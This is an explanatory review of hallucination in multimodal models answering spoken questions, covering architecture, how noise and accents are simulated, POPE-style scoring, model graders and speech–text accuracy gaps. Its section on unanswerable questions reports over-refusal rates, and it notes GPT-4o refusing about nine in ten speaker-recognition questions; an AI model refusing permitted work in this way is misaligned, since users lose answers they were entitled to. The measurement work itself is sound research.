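# Hallucination in multimodal language models that answer spoken questions, and how noise and accents change it

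## How a model answers a spoken question, and where a false answer can arise

Multimodal language models generate text from images, sound or video as well as from written text. A speech-input model takes a question as recorded speech, without a separate program that first transcribes it. Multimodal models sometimes hallucinate, which means they give a fluent but unsupported answer, such as reporting an object that is absent from a photograph or stating something false about the world. Background noise and unfamiliar accents can make hallucination more frequent, for at least three possible reasons. The model may identify the wrong words, rely on what is usually true, or answer even though it could not make out the question at all.

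Millions of people can now ask computers questions this way. Google's newest such model is Gemini 4 Live, which Li and Crew (2026) announced on December 2 in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) lists the Gemini app and Search among the products that run it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*, its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live, takes audio, text and one still image per second, so a user can point a camera at something and ask about it aloud.

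### From sound wave to answer

If a photograph shows a ski slope with no snowboard and a person asks, "Is there a snowboard in the picture?", the right answer is no.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the first steps in processing a spoken question. The model takes in audio at 16,000 samples per second, so a two-second question starts as 32,000 numbers. The model converts these into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds, or about 200 columns in all. An audio encoder, a neural network, then condenses the columns sixteenfold into 12 or 13 vectors (long lists of numbers), one for roughly every 160 milliseconds. The word "snowboard" takes perhaps half a second to say, so it is covered by about three vectors, though the encoder also mixes in information from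 the neighboring sound.

The encoder produces these vectors rather than words, but its training relied heavily on text. The Qwen team trained it on 40 million hours of audio, paired with text from the team's own speech recognizer. The older Qwen2.5-Omni uses a modified encoder from Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech recognizer, according to *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026). Because the encoder in a speech-input model is often closely related to a speech recognizer, the two probably struggle with similar recordings.

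The backbone, the text language model at the center of the system, cannot use the encoder's vectors directly. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called an embedding. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, describe the standard design as a speech encoder, a learned bridge that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the backbone can use, and a pretrained language model. In their own system, the encoder produces vectors of 1,280 numbers and the backbone takes vectors of 3,584.

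The simplest connector is a projection, which is one matrix multiplication or a small network with trained weights. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of models that take images, describes another type, in which learned queries extract information from the encoder's output. Hsu and colleagues use a stricter connector, in which every output must be a weighted average of 16 embeddings from the backbone's vocabulary, so each slice of sound enters as a blend of word pieces. In MiniMind-O, a small open model, the projected vectors replace the contents of the positions reserved for sound and images in the input sequence, according to the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026).

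An image encoder cuts the photograph into small squares and turns them into vectors, which pass through their own connector. Google's smaller Gemma 4 models use squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a maximum of 70 to 1,120 image vectors, depending on the setting. The photograph can therefore take up far more of the backbone's input than the spoken question does.

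The backbone then writes the answer one token at a time. If y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

P(answer | input) = P(y₁ | input) × P(y₂ | input, y₁) × P(y₃ | input, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the entire input and the tokens already written. The first token largely determines the answer to the snowboard question. If the model starts with "Yes", every later token depends on it, and a detail such as "leaning against the fence" becomes a natural continuation. The photograph affects all these probabilities, but no separate step checks the finished sentence against it. In Qwen3.5-Omni, a component called the Thinker writes this text, and another, the Talker, turns it into speech.

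Some current models lack several of these parts. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, Gemma 4 12B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, has no audio or image encoder. It cuts the raw sound into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 samples, and a single projection turns each chunk into a vector for the backbone. All further processing of the sound must happen in the backbone's 48 layers, which is why *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) uses this model to study how sound becomes language.

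Evidence in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) suggests that the early layers take over the encoder's job, but perhaps not all of it. The same paper cites Ding's measurements of word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. On GigaSpeech, a collection of English recordings, the rate was 23.9% for Gemma 4 12B, which has no audio encoder, and 11.8% and 11.1% for the two smaller Gemma 4 models, which have one. Gemma 4 12B does about as well as the better of the small models at translating German speech into English, scoring 41.9 on the BLEU scale against 42.0, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The encoder-free design makes errors harder to trace, because there is no obvious point where the model finishes processing the speech and starts producing the answer.

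### Writing the question down first

In a transcribe-then-answer system, which most papers call a cascade, a speech recognizer transcribes the question and a text model then answers it. Another program can read the answer aloud. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* still lists this as one of three options, and its sample code uses GPT-6 Astra as the text model. The system suits developers who want to store the transcript or check it before the model replies.

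For the snowboard question, the text model receives the photograph and one line of text, which is all the information it has about the sound. The line doesn't record the speaker's tone of voice. It also doesn't show how confident the recognizer was in "snowball" rather than "snowboard", so the model lacks that information unless the developer passes on the recognizer's confidence scores separately.

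Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the loss in terms of information. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the right answer, and let I(A; Y) measure how much the audio reveals about the answer. The surplus in the sound is then

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

The recognizer computes the transcript from the audio, so the audio holds at least as much information about the answer as the transcript does. The surplus can be large when the question is whether the speaker is being sarcastic, but it is close to zero for a clearly recorded question about a snowboard, where only the words matter. Billa hypothesizes that when the surplus is close to zero, a speech-input model and a transcribe-then-answer system with the same backbone should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. If noise causes the recognizer to miss a word, the audio may still hold a trace of it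 that a speech-input model could in principle use.

OpenAI sells both a single-model design and a mixed design. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, one of a line of models that interpret the audio, decide what to do and reply in speech within one session. In GPT-Live-1, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), one model listens and speaks at the same time and can hand harder reasoning to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. The specification page, OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, lists audio and text as inputs but not images, so an application answering the snowboard question would have to send the photograph to the text model separately. If the voice model got a word wrong, it could pass the error to the text model, much as happens in a cascade.

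### What counts as a hallucination

When a model answers a spoken question, a hallucination is a substantive answer that the image, the recording or the facts do not support. An example is "Yes, there is a snowboard" when the image shows a slope without one.

Bai and colleagues call it a faithfulness hallucination when a model's text departs from the input or the user's instructions, and a factuality hallucination when it departs from verifiable facts. An answer can have one fault without the other. Suppose a man in a recording calls Sydney the capital of Australia. If somebody asks the model which city he named, "Canberra" is the wrong answer, even though Canberra is the capital. If the question is simply what the capital of Australia is, "Sydney" matches the recording but is false. Studies of recordings usually need to compare the answer with the input. The instructions to models in *Lost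 in Speech* (2026), for instance, define hallucinations as contradictions, fabricated details or inconsistencies relative to the audio.

Research on hallucinations about images concentrates on objects. Bai and colleagues sort the errors into objects that are not in the image, wrong attributes such as color, and wrong relations between objects that are in the image. A model can also overlook something that is present. This is also inconsistent with the image, but human judges mind it less than an invention, and researchers study it less.

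Mishearing is a separate failure, in which the model gets the speaker's words wrong, whether or not its answer is right. For example, a model asked whether there is a snowboard on a slope may hear "snowball" and still correctly answer no if the slope has neither.

Not every wrong answer is a hallucination. In one of Billa's tests, systems sorted spoken news items by topic. Ultravox, an open speech-input model, and a transcribe-then-answer system with the same backbone both filed an item about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft under business, where the answer key had science and technology. Both systems got the words right and invented nothing, but they divided the two topics differently from the answer key. A debatable topic label asserts much less than a wrong "yes" about a snowboard, which asserts that an object exists, though the boundary between hallucinations and other errors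 is not always this clear.

### Three routes to a false answer

Suppose now that the model answers "Yes" to the snowboard question, and there is no snowboard.

The model may have answered a different question from the one the user asked. If it recovered "Is there a snowman in the picture?" and a snowman stands beside the lift, its answer is correct for that question but wrong for the user's. Billa gives a real case from a test of everyday reasoning, in which a question mentioned a mountie at a subway. Ultravox and its matched transcribe-then-answer system both turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada. Both chose New York instead of the correct answer, Toronto.

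The model may also have recovered every word but answered from the usual association between ski slopes and snowboards. Such associations are part of its language-model prior, which is what it treats as likely before it processes the input. A model learns this prior mainly from text, and adding a speech encoder need not change it much. Hsu and colleagues trained 8.6% of their system's parameters and left the rest frozen. A model can also be biased toward a particular answer. Bai and colleagues point out that the conversations in image training data mostly describe what a picture contains and include few questions about absent things. They also cite studies in which models tend to answer "Yes" whatever the question.

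A passing truck might also drown out the middle of the sentence, so that the model answers "Yes" to "Is there a … in the picture?" The model should instead abstain by saying that the question was unclear or that there is no way to answer it. Token-by-token generation doesn't force it to abstain, because the formula assigns probabilities to continuations whether or not the input is clear. The model will reply "Sorry, could you repeat that?" only if training has made that reply likely in such a situation. Bai and colleagues describe refusals as rare in the training data for image models, but developers can add them. Google's engineers included examples of hedging and refusal in the later training of Gemma 4 and found that factuality scores improved with no loss elsewhere, though that result is not specific to inaudible questions.

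More than one route can also contribute to the same false answer. The change from "mountie" to "Amante" does not by itself explain New York, which most likely came from an expectation about subways. The answer alone rarely shows which route produced it, so the main evidence on which route dominates comes from studies that compare answers with transcripts or examine the model's internals.

### Expectation against sound

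Expectation can enter even earlier, when a listener works out what the words were. Probability theory has a rule for a listener who makes the best possible use of a sound:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability of a particular string of words given the sound. P(sound | words) measures how well those words would account for the sound. P(words) is the prior, the probability that someone would say those words, judged before hearing the sound. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener computes the product for every candidate and rescales the results to add up to one. With only two candidates, it is easier to multiply odds.

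Suppose someone asks about a skiff, a small boat, and the only other candidate is the much more common word "ski". The prior odds of "skiff" to "ski" are 1 to 9, so "skiff" becomes the more probable word only if the sound fits it more than nine times better than it fits "ski". A clear recording fits "skiff" twenty times better, which raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. If noise covers the final consonant and the sound fits "skiff" only twice as well, the odds are 2 to 9. "Ski" is then more probable, at about 82%, even though the sound still favors "skiff".

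An unfamiliar accent can be worse than noise because it can make the listener's estimate of P(sound | words) wrong. If the listener learned how "skiff" sounds from speakers with other accents, even a clean recording may favor "ski". A photograph of a lake makes a question about a skiff more probable, and if it brings the prior to even odds, the 2 to 1 evidence from the noisy recording is enough to favor "skiff". A photograph of a ski slope makes the rare word harder to recover.

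The same multiplication applies in the next step, when the listener has the words and must decide whether the object is in the photograph. The photograph replaces the sound, and how often slopes contain that object replaces the word's frequency. Mishearing and expectation are not always rival explanations, because expectation can cause mishearing, as it did in the noisy skiff case.

This describes an ideal listener, not the network. Many older speech recognizers kept one model of sounds and another of word sequences, and combined their scores. A speech-input model does not have these separate parts. Training adjusts its weights until it predicts tokens well, but this does not guarantee that it balances the sound and the prior correctly. An ideal listener also keeps track of its uncertainty. At odds of 2 to 9, it has nearly a one-in-five chance of being wrong about "ski", and it can ask the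 speaker to repeat the question. A bare transcript that reads "ski" does not record that uncertainty, and a speech-input model may or may not preserve it.

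## How tests degrade the question and count hallucinated answers

Most tests of spoken questions begin as written tests. Researchers turn questions with known answers into recordings, often degrade the recordings on purpose, and compare the model's answers with the answer key. A change in the answers can be attributed to the speech only if nothing but the form of the question has changed, which is hard to ensure in practice.

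### Turning a written question into a recording

Many written questions contain symbols that nobody would say aloud. *HAVE-Bench*, a set of questions about images and sounds, includes a geometry problem in which a typeset formula relates two angles. GPT-4o rewrites the formula as "angle A equals five halves times angle B" so a text-to-speech program can read it. GPT-4o also turns fill-in-the-blank items into full questions and replaces image placeholders with phrases such as "the information in the figure".

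Rewriting could itself make a question easier or harder, so *HAVE-Bench* compares typed questions in their original and rewritten wording. Across seven models, the scores differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Even a difference that small can matter, because the best of the seven lost only about 2 points when the questions were spoken. Questions like "Is there a snowboard in the picture?" avoid the problem because they need no rewriting.

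Some test designers leave out awkward questions. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) dropped mathematics and computer science from one set of multiple-choice questions, kept only short instructions in another part of the test, and limited every recording to 30 seconds. They also checked the synthesized recordings by hand. These choices make the test of speech cleaner, but it covers a narrower range of questions than people type.

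Synthesized speech lets researchers control the voice. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Spoken Queries Under Diverse Acoustic Conditions*, used one synthetic speaker for all their questions about photographs, so differences between speakers cannot explain their results. Using one speaker also means their test cannot show how the models would do with other voices. Human recordings include a variety of voices, but the microphone and the room change along with the voice.

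Chen and colleagues compared questions that volunteers had recorded on their own devices with synthesized versions of the same questions. All six systems did better on the synthesized versions. Five of them gained at most 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, while VITA, an open speech-input model, rose from 2.15 to 3.21. The volunteers' recordings were also noisier, so the gap combines the effects of a human voice and an ordinary microphone. *HAVE-Bench* found differences of at most 2.6 points, in both directions, between synthesized speech and professional recordings, but the two sets of recordings covered different questions. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) found that a conclusion they had drawn from synthesized speech failed on human recordings.

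People reading a question aloud also speak more smoothly than people making one up as they go. Chen and colleagues tried to make synthetic speech less smooth by having GPT-4o add slips to the text before synthesis, as in "What's the nocebo I mean, the placebo phenomenon?" A synthesizer still pronounces the slip clearly, which a real speaker might not.

### Adding noise, echo and gaps

Researchers usually state the strength of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

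SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At 5 dB it has about 3.2 times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

To reach a chosen SNR, the researcher measures the average power of the speech and the noise, then turns the noise up or down before adding it to the speech. Suppose the speech has a power of 1, the noise has a power of 4, and the target is 5 dB. The noise power must fall to 1/3.16, or about 0.32. Power grows with the square of the amplitude, so the researcher multiplies every sample of the noise by √(0.32/4), or about 0.28.

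Because both powers are averages, the SNR does not determine which words the noise covers. A dog's bark during "snowboard" can hide the only word that distinguishes this question from hundreds of others, while the same bark half a second later may cover only "in the". Steady rain at the same SNR covers every word a little. A single score at 5 dB therefore averages over questions that are still clear and questions missing their key word.

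Park and colleagues used signal-to-noise ratios of 5 and 0 dB, with animal, natural, human, indoor and outdoor sounds from ESC-50, a public collection of environmental recordings. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognizers at 20, 10 and 0 dB. The 20 dB condition is very mild, because the speech has a hundred times as much power as the noise.

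Several people talking at once make a different kind of noise, usually called babble. It occupies the same frequencies as the question and contains speech sounds, so a listener can pick up someone else's word. Chen and colleagues included both babble and white noise, a steady hiss with equal power at all frequencies. The human sounds in ESC-50 are sounds such as coughing and laughter, so the test by Park and colleagues does not cover background conversation.

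Echo makes each sound overlap the ones that follow. It is usually measured by reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fall by 60 dB, or to a millionth of its power, after the source stops. Ginjala and colleagues used reverberation times of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 seconds. At 1.0 seconds, "snowboard" is still fading while the speaker says "in the picture".

In one condition, Ginjala and colleagues also inserted a silence at a random point in the recording, lasting 25%, 50% or 75% as long as the utterance. In another, they set 10%, 20% or 30% of the audio to zero, spread over several chunks. The inserted silence leaves all the speech in place, although they describe both edits as removing acoustic information. It therefore tests whether a gap alone can make a system write words that nobody said. Chen and colleagues dropped random pieces of the signal to imitate a bad connection, removed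 high frequencies to imitate a distant speaker, and cut off the loudest peaks to imitate an overloaded microphone.

Degradations with the same severity label can affect a system very differently. In the test by Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recognizer built around a language model, had a word error rate of 4.7% on the original recordings. The rate was 5.0% with "severe" echo, the longest tested, and 7.4% with noise at 0 dB, but 33.9% with "severe" deletion, which removed 30% of the audio. These degradations are also all artificial. For example, people raise their voices in a noisy room, and adding noise to a quiet recording doesn't reproduce that change.

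Deletion can also make the answer key wrong. If a deleted chunk contained "snowboard", the model should ask for the question to be repeated instead of answering "no". A key that still lists "no" would mark a lucky guess correct and the request wrong. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Pardon?* by choosing what to delete. They replace the part of the recording that gives the answer with silence or white noise, which makes the item unanswerable. In a companion version, they mask only a small grammatical word such as "the", so the item remains answerable. Human listeners confirmed that the unanswerable items had lost the information needed to answer.

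### Varying the accent

The easiest way to vary the accent is to synthesize it. Chen and colleagues produced Australian, British, American and Indian versions of the same written questions, which keeps the wording constant. They also used recordings by real speakers from 11 regions, including Kenya, the Philippines and two parts of India. Real Indian and Philippine accents reduced scores more than the synthesized Indian accent did. They attribute this to synthesized accents staying too close to standard English. That is plausible, but the real and synthesized recordings also differed in their questions and scoring methods.

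Another approach is to have many people read the same sentences. In Fair-Speech, a collection from Meta that Ginjala and colleagues used, speakers of English in the United States made about 26,000 recordings from the same set of prompts. No group can do worse because it got harder words, but the groups can still differ in other ways that affect the results. The recognizer Whisper-large-v3 had a higher word error rate for native speakers of English (8.2%) than for native speakers of Mandarin (3.8%). Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the ethnic make-up of the English group, which included disproportionately many Black and Native American speakers.

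They also used Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection in which volunteers state their own accent and read different sentences. Its recordings cover more kinds of speech, but the effects of accent are harder to separate from those of vocabulary.

For unscripted speech, researchers have to use recordings that people made for other purposes. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) uses companies' earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries. It can be hard to establish what someone said in such recordings. The annotators often found errors in the published transcripts, and the person who settled disagreements corrected them but marked 14% of the examples as inaudible. The calls show how systems handle real accented speech, but they don't isolate the effect of accent, because the speakers also differ in what they say and in the telephone lines they use.

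### Scoring yes/no questions about objects

The snowboard question follows a pattern from POPE, a test that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, an image collection with labels for 80 kinds of object, and wrote six questions about each, three about objects in the photograph and three about objects absent from it.

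POPE has three versions, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks them at random, so a photograph of a ski slope might come with a question about a toaster. The popular version uses the most common objects in the collection, such as chairs. The adversarial version uses the objects that most often appear with those in the photograph, such as a snowboard on a ski slope. If a model says "yes" to absent snowboards much more often than to absent toasters, it is probably relying on which objects usually appear together, though a snowboard is also easier than a toaster to confuse with a pair of skis.

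In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked POPE's answer key by having two people relabel all the photographs and agree on each answer. Of the "yes" answers in the key, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. The original labelers had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle, for instance, and parsley for broccoli. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The corrected set reverses the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. MM-Hallu's dataset page for RePOPE lists 8,185 questions, 3,539 with the answer "yes" and 4,646 with the answer "no".

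The corrections changed the model rankings. Averaged over the three versions, InternVL2.5-26B ranked first of 17 models under the old labels and tenth under the new ones. On the random version, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, because many of them had been counted as correct under the old labels. POPE is still used, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

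Every answer to a yes/no question falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a "yes" about an object that is present, and a false positive (FP) is a "yes" about one that is absent. A true negative (TN) is a "no" about an absent object, and a false negative (FN) is a "no" about one that is present. The usual scores are:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all questions
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
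- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The false-alarm rate is the share of absent objects that the model reports as present, which makes it the closest measure of hallucination for these questions. The following invented example has 100 questions about present objects and 100 about absent ones.

| | Model A | Model B | Always "yes" |
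|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| False negatives | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| False positives | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| True negatives | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 75% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| F1 | 81.8% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% | 100% |

A model that says "yes" to everything has perfect recall, because it never misses an object that is present, and its F1 still looks respectable. Li and colleagues found that MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question on the popular and adversarial versions of POPE, which gave it exactly the scores in the last column. High recall is therefore not evidence that a model understood the question. Recall rose while precision fell in the noisy tests by Park and colleagues.

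Models A and B have the same accuracy, but A invents objects three times as often. A also has the higher F1, the main score in POPE, because F1 doesn't count true negatives, which are cases where the model correctly says that an object is absent.

Many papers omit the false-alarm rate, but it follows from the scores they do report:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × ("yes" questions / "no" questions)

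The last factor is 1 in POPE, which asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects. For InstructBLIP, the best model Li and colleagues tested, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 16% on the random version and 45% on the adversarial one. Its recall was 93.9% and 93.3%, so the difference came almost entirely from questions about absent objects.

The balance between "yes" and "no" questions also affects accuracy. In RePOPE, a model that always said "no" would be right 57% of the time. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* uses a second set with one present and three absent objects per image, where always saying "no" would score 75%.

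None of these formulas accounts for a reply such as "Sorry, I didn't catch that." A researcher has to exclude it, count it as wrong or treat it as a "no", and each choice gives a different score. The difference is small for typed questions but can be large in loud noise.

### Grading open answers with another model

When a model answers in its own words, someone has to judge whether the answer matches the reference. String matching, which compares the letters in the two texts, is easy but unreliable. Nesterenko and colleagues found that it had marked "oxygen therapy" wrong because the reference was "oxygen supplementation", and "thirty-two degrees Celsius" wrong because the reference was "32 °C". When they used a grading model instead, measured accuracy on human-read passages rose by as much as 30 percentage points. String matching had lowered the transcribe-then-answer system's score the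 most because that system's answers more often differed in wording from the reference.

A grading model typically receives the question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and returns a verdict. To check the grader, researchers have people judge a sample of the same answers. For *HAVE-Bench*, two people independently judged each of 1,350 answers from three models. The grader, GPT-4o, agreed with them 97.1% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (97.9%).

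Nesterenko and colleagues compared seven grader set-ups on 93 answers that they had graded by hand, and chose one built on Qwen3-8B that agreed with them on 88. One plausible improvement, telling the grader not to reward long answers, reduced agreement from 92% to 89% because the grader began to treat length as a sign of correctness. The 93 answers came from questions that required an inference about synthesized recordings, but the grader was mainly used for questions about facts stated directly in human recordings. Its accuracy there could be higher or lower than 95%.

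A grader can agree with people on average and still rank systems incorrectly. Chen and colleagues scored the same factual answers with GPT-4o-mini and with PANDA, an automatic answer checker. Scores from both methods correlate strongly with human judgment, but the two ranked systems differently on typed questions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 75% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 94% of those from GPT-4o, while PANDA accepted 78% of Llama's and 63% of GPT-4o's.

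An answer correctly graded "incorrect" is not necessarily a hallucination. Under the grading instructions in *HAVE-Bench*, an answer is incorrect if it contradicts the reference or leaves out key information. The 1-to-5 scores that Chen and colleagues used for general requests are an even less direct measure of hallucination, since an answer can lose points without containing anything false. Counting hallucinations requires a grader that separates false statements from omissions and refusals.

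### Scoring questions that have no answer

For unanswerable questions there is no reference answer to match. What matters is whether the model answers at all, and Nesterenko and colleagues use two rates to measure this:

hallucination rate = substantive answers to unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

over-refusal rate = abstentions on answerable questions / all answerable questions

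A bad model can have a perfect score on either hallucination rate or over-refusal rate alone. If it always abstains, its hallucination rate is zero, but it is useless. The over-refusal rate is zero for any model that never abstains, even though such a model invents an answer whenever the evidence is missing.

Lowering one of the two rates can also raise the other. On a set of synthesized recordings, Nesterenko and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio, an open speech-input model, answered 92.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 6.7% of the answerable ones. When they instructed it to use only the recording and to say so if the recording lacked the information, the hallucination rate fell to 17.5%, but the over-refusal rate rose to 61.7%. Reporting only the hallucination rate would therefore overstate the improvement. Text models show a similar pattern. According to *PhantomBench* (2026),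 models that often abstain when asked about nonexistent concepts also tend to abstain more on real ones.

The hallucination rate also depends on the instructions. Nesterenko and colleagues count any substantive answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination, whatever it states. In their plain prompt, they tell the model to listen to the audio and answer, without forbidding general knowledge. So a model that correctly supplies a fact missing from the recording would count as hallucinating, although many users would be happy with the answer. This objection is weaker when the prompt restricts the model to the recording.

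Huang and colleagues score a model by the harmonic mean of C, its accuracy on answerable recordings, and R, its average mark on unanswerable ones. On an unanswerable recording, a request for the missing information earns 1, a general refusal 0.5 and anything else 0. The harmonic mean, 2CR / (C + R), is low if either part is low, and it is zero for a model that always answers or always refuses. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-Omni had a C of 77.3% and an R of 1.0%, which gives a harmonic mean of 2%, compared with an ordinary average of 39%.

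The mark R still cannot replace the hallucination rate. An R of 50% could mean that the model gave a general refusal every time and invented nothing, or that it asked for clarification half the time and invented an answer the other half.

### Lower accuracy and more word errors

Noise can lower accuracy without causing any hallucination, because a model may overlook more objects, refuse more often or ask people to repeat themselves. In an extreme case from *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a test of speech understanding in Southeast Asian languages, GPT-4o scored only about 14% at recognizing speakers because it refused about nine in ten questions. It was right whenever it answered. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's privacy rules caused the refusals.

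Word error rate measures how accurately a recognizer transcribes the question, which is a separate stage from answering it. If a recognizer turns "Is there a snowboard in the picture?" into "Is there snowboard in picture?", it drops two of seven words, an error rate of 29%, but the question is still clear. If it transcribes "snowboard" as "snowball", the error rate is only 14%, but the question is now about a different object.

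The word error rate also doesn't show whether a recognizer invented text. Barański and colleagues had people check seven recognizers' transcripts of 3,611 recordings, on which the recognizers tended to disagree, and mark words that matched no sound in the recording. Error rates overlapped widely between transcripts with and without invented words, and some transcripts with invented words had rates as low as 6.25%. Counting each type of error separately is more informative. On Indian-accented recordings, Ginjala and colleagues measured similar word error rates for Whisper-small (17.6%) and Whisper-large-v3 (19.0%), but added words made up 18% of the small model's errors and 51% of the large model's.

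Even studies that count invented text directly may not count the same thing. Ginjala and colleagues treat a phrase that a recognizer keeps repeating as a type of hallucination. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) classes repetitive nonsense as a different kind of error, and Barański and colleagues label repeated phrases separately.

A model that takes speech as input may answer without producing a transcript to score. A researcher can ask it to transcribe the same recording in a separate run, but the model may have recovered less of the speech when answering than it does when transcribing.

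## The same question typed and spoken in clean audio

A model's speech–text gap is its score on typed questions minus its score on the same questions spoken aloud. In clean audio, the gap measures how much speech lowers the model's score without the effect of noise.

### Spoken questions about images

In *HAVE-Bench*, all seven models did worse on spoken questions about images than on typed ones. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the last column is the difference between the scores for the reworded text and the speech.

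| Model | Typed, original wording | Typed, reworded for speech | Spoken | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 70.9 | 71.5 | 69.1 | 2.4 |
| Ming-Lite-Omni | 71.3 | 70.6 | 65.7 | 4.9 |
| Ola | 68.0 | 67.8 | 62.6 | 5.2 |
| VITA-1.5 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 1.6 |
| MiniCPM-o | 61.1 | 62.1 | 58.1 | 4.0 |
| Megrez-3B-Omni | 59.3 | 59.0 | 47.8 | 11.2 |

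The reworded text is the better baseline because it contains exactly the words in the recording. Using it reduces VITA-1.5's loss from 3.1 to 1.6 points, so rewording may account for about half of the original loss. For the other six models, the choice of baseline changes the loss by at most one point. A model's score on typed questions doesn't predict how much it loses in speech. Qwen2.5-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni score within a point of each other on the reworded text, but Ming-Lite-Omni loses twice as much in speech.

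The second control tests whether the synthesized voice caused the lower scores. Every model scored lower on speech than on typed text, both with synthesized speech and on the 400 questions recorded by professional speakers. Megrez-3B-Omni scored 48.5% with synthesized speech and 45.9% with human speech, so an artificial voice cannot be the main reason for its loss. The evidence is weaker for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 72.2% on the human recordings, only a point below its typed score. With 400 questions, sampling error alone could produce a difference several times that size.

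The researchers suspect that the models don't fully transfer their ability to reason about text and images to speech and images. That fits the results, but mishearing could also explain them. A model that misheard the key word in one spoken question out of twenty would lose points with either kind of voice, while its typed scores would stay high with either wording.

### Puzzles about who tells the truth

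Much larger losses appear in one kind of logic puzzle. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave two open speech-input models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, 1,000 questions of four types, once as text and once as synthesized speech. One type, called "web of lies", is a chain of claims. In one example, Alexis tells the truth, Shenna says that Alexis does, Yolanda says that Shenna does, and so on through Ka to Inga. The question is whether Inga tells the truth, and the answer is yes.

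Qwen2.5-Omni answered 86.8% of the typed puzzles correctly, and Phi-4-Multimodal answered 91.6%. On the spoken puzzles they scored 52.8% and 50.8%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

A score at chance does not mean that the models lost everything in the recording, because these puzzles magnify small errors. Suppose a model gets each of n claims backward with probability e, independently of the others. Two reversals cancel out, so its chance of a correct final answer is

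½ + ½ × (1 − 2e)ⁿ

On a question with four claims, the model answers correctly 92% of the time if its error rate is 2% per claim, but only 56% of the time if its error rate is 20%. The same error rates would do far less damage on a question about a snowboard, which doesn't depend on a chain of claims.

Hsu, Tian and colleagues attribute the slips to the way a speech encoder compresses sound. They say compression preserves the overall meaning but blurs the boundaries between words, so the model mixes up which claim belongs to which person. They call this a failure of entity binding. Other teams have looked for the cause of the gap inside models or tried to remove it through training. Hsu, Tian and colleagues instead changed only the prompt, telling the models to list everyone mentioned, write down each person's claim, work through the claims in order and then answer.

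Spoken accuracy rose to 69.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 75.2% for Phi-4-Multimodal, recovering 48% and 60% of the accuracy lost relative to the original typed scores. The models could therefore extract much more from the recordings than their first answers suggested.

The list helped even when the names in it were wrong. Without the new prompt, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "No" to the puzzle about Inga. With the prompt, it listed Alexis, Shanna, Yolanda, Cass and Ignatia, getting three of the five names wrong, but still reasoned its way to "yes". The model only needs to keep the people apart, so "Cass" works as well as "Ka" if it refers to the same person throughout.

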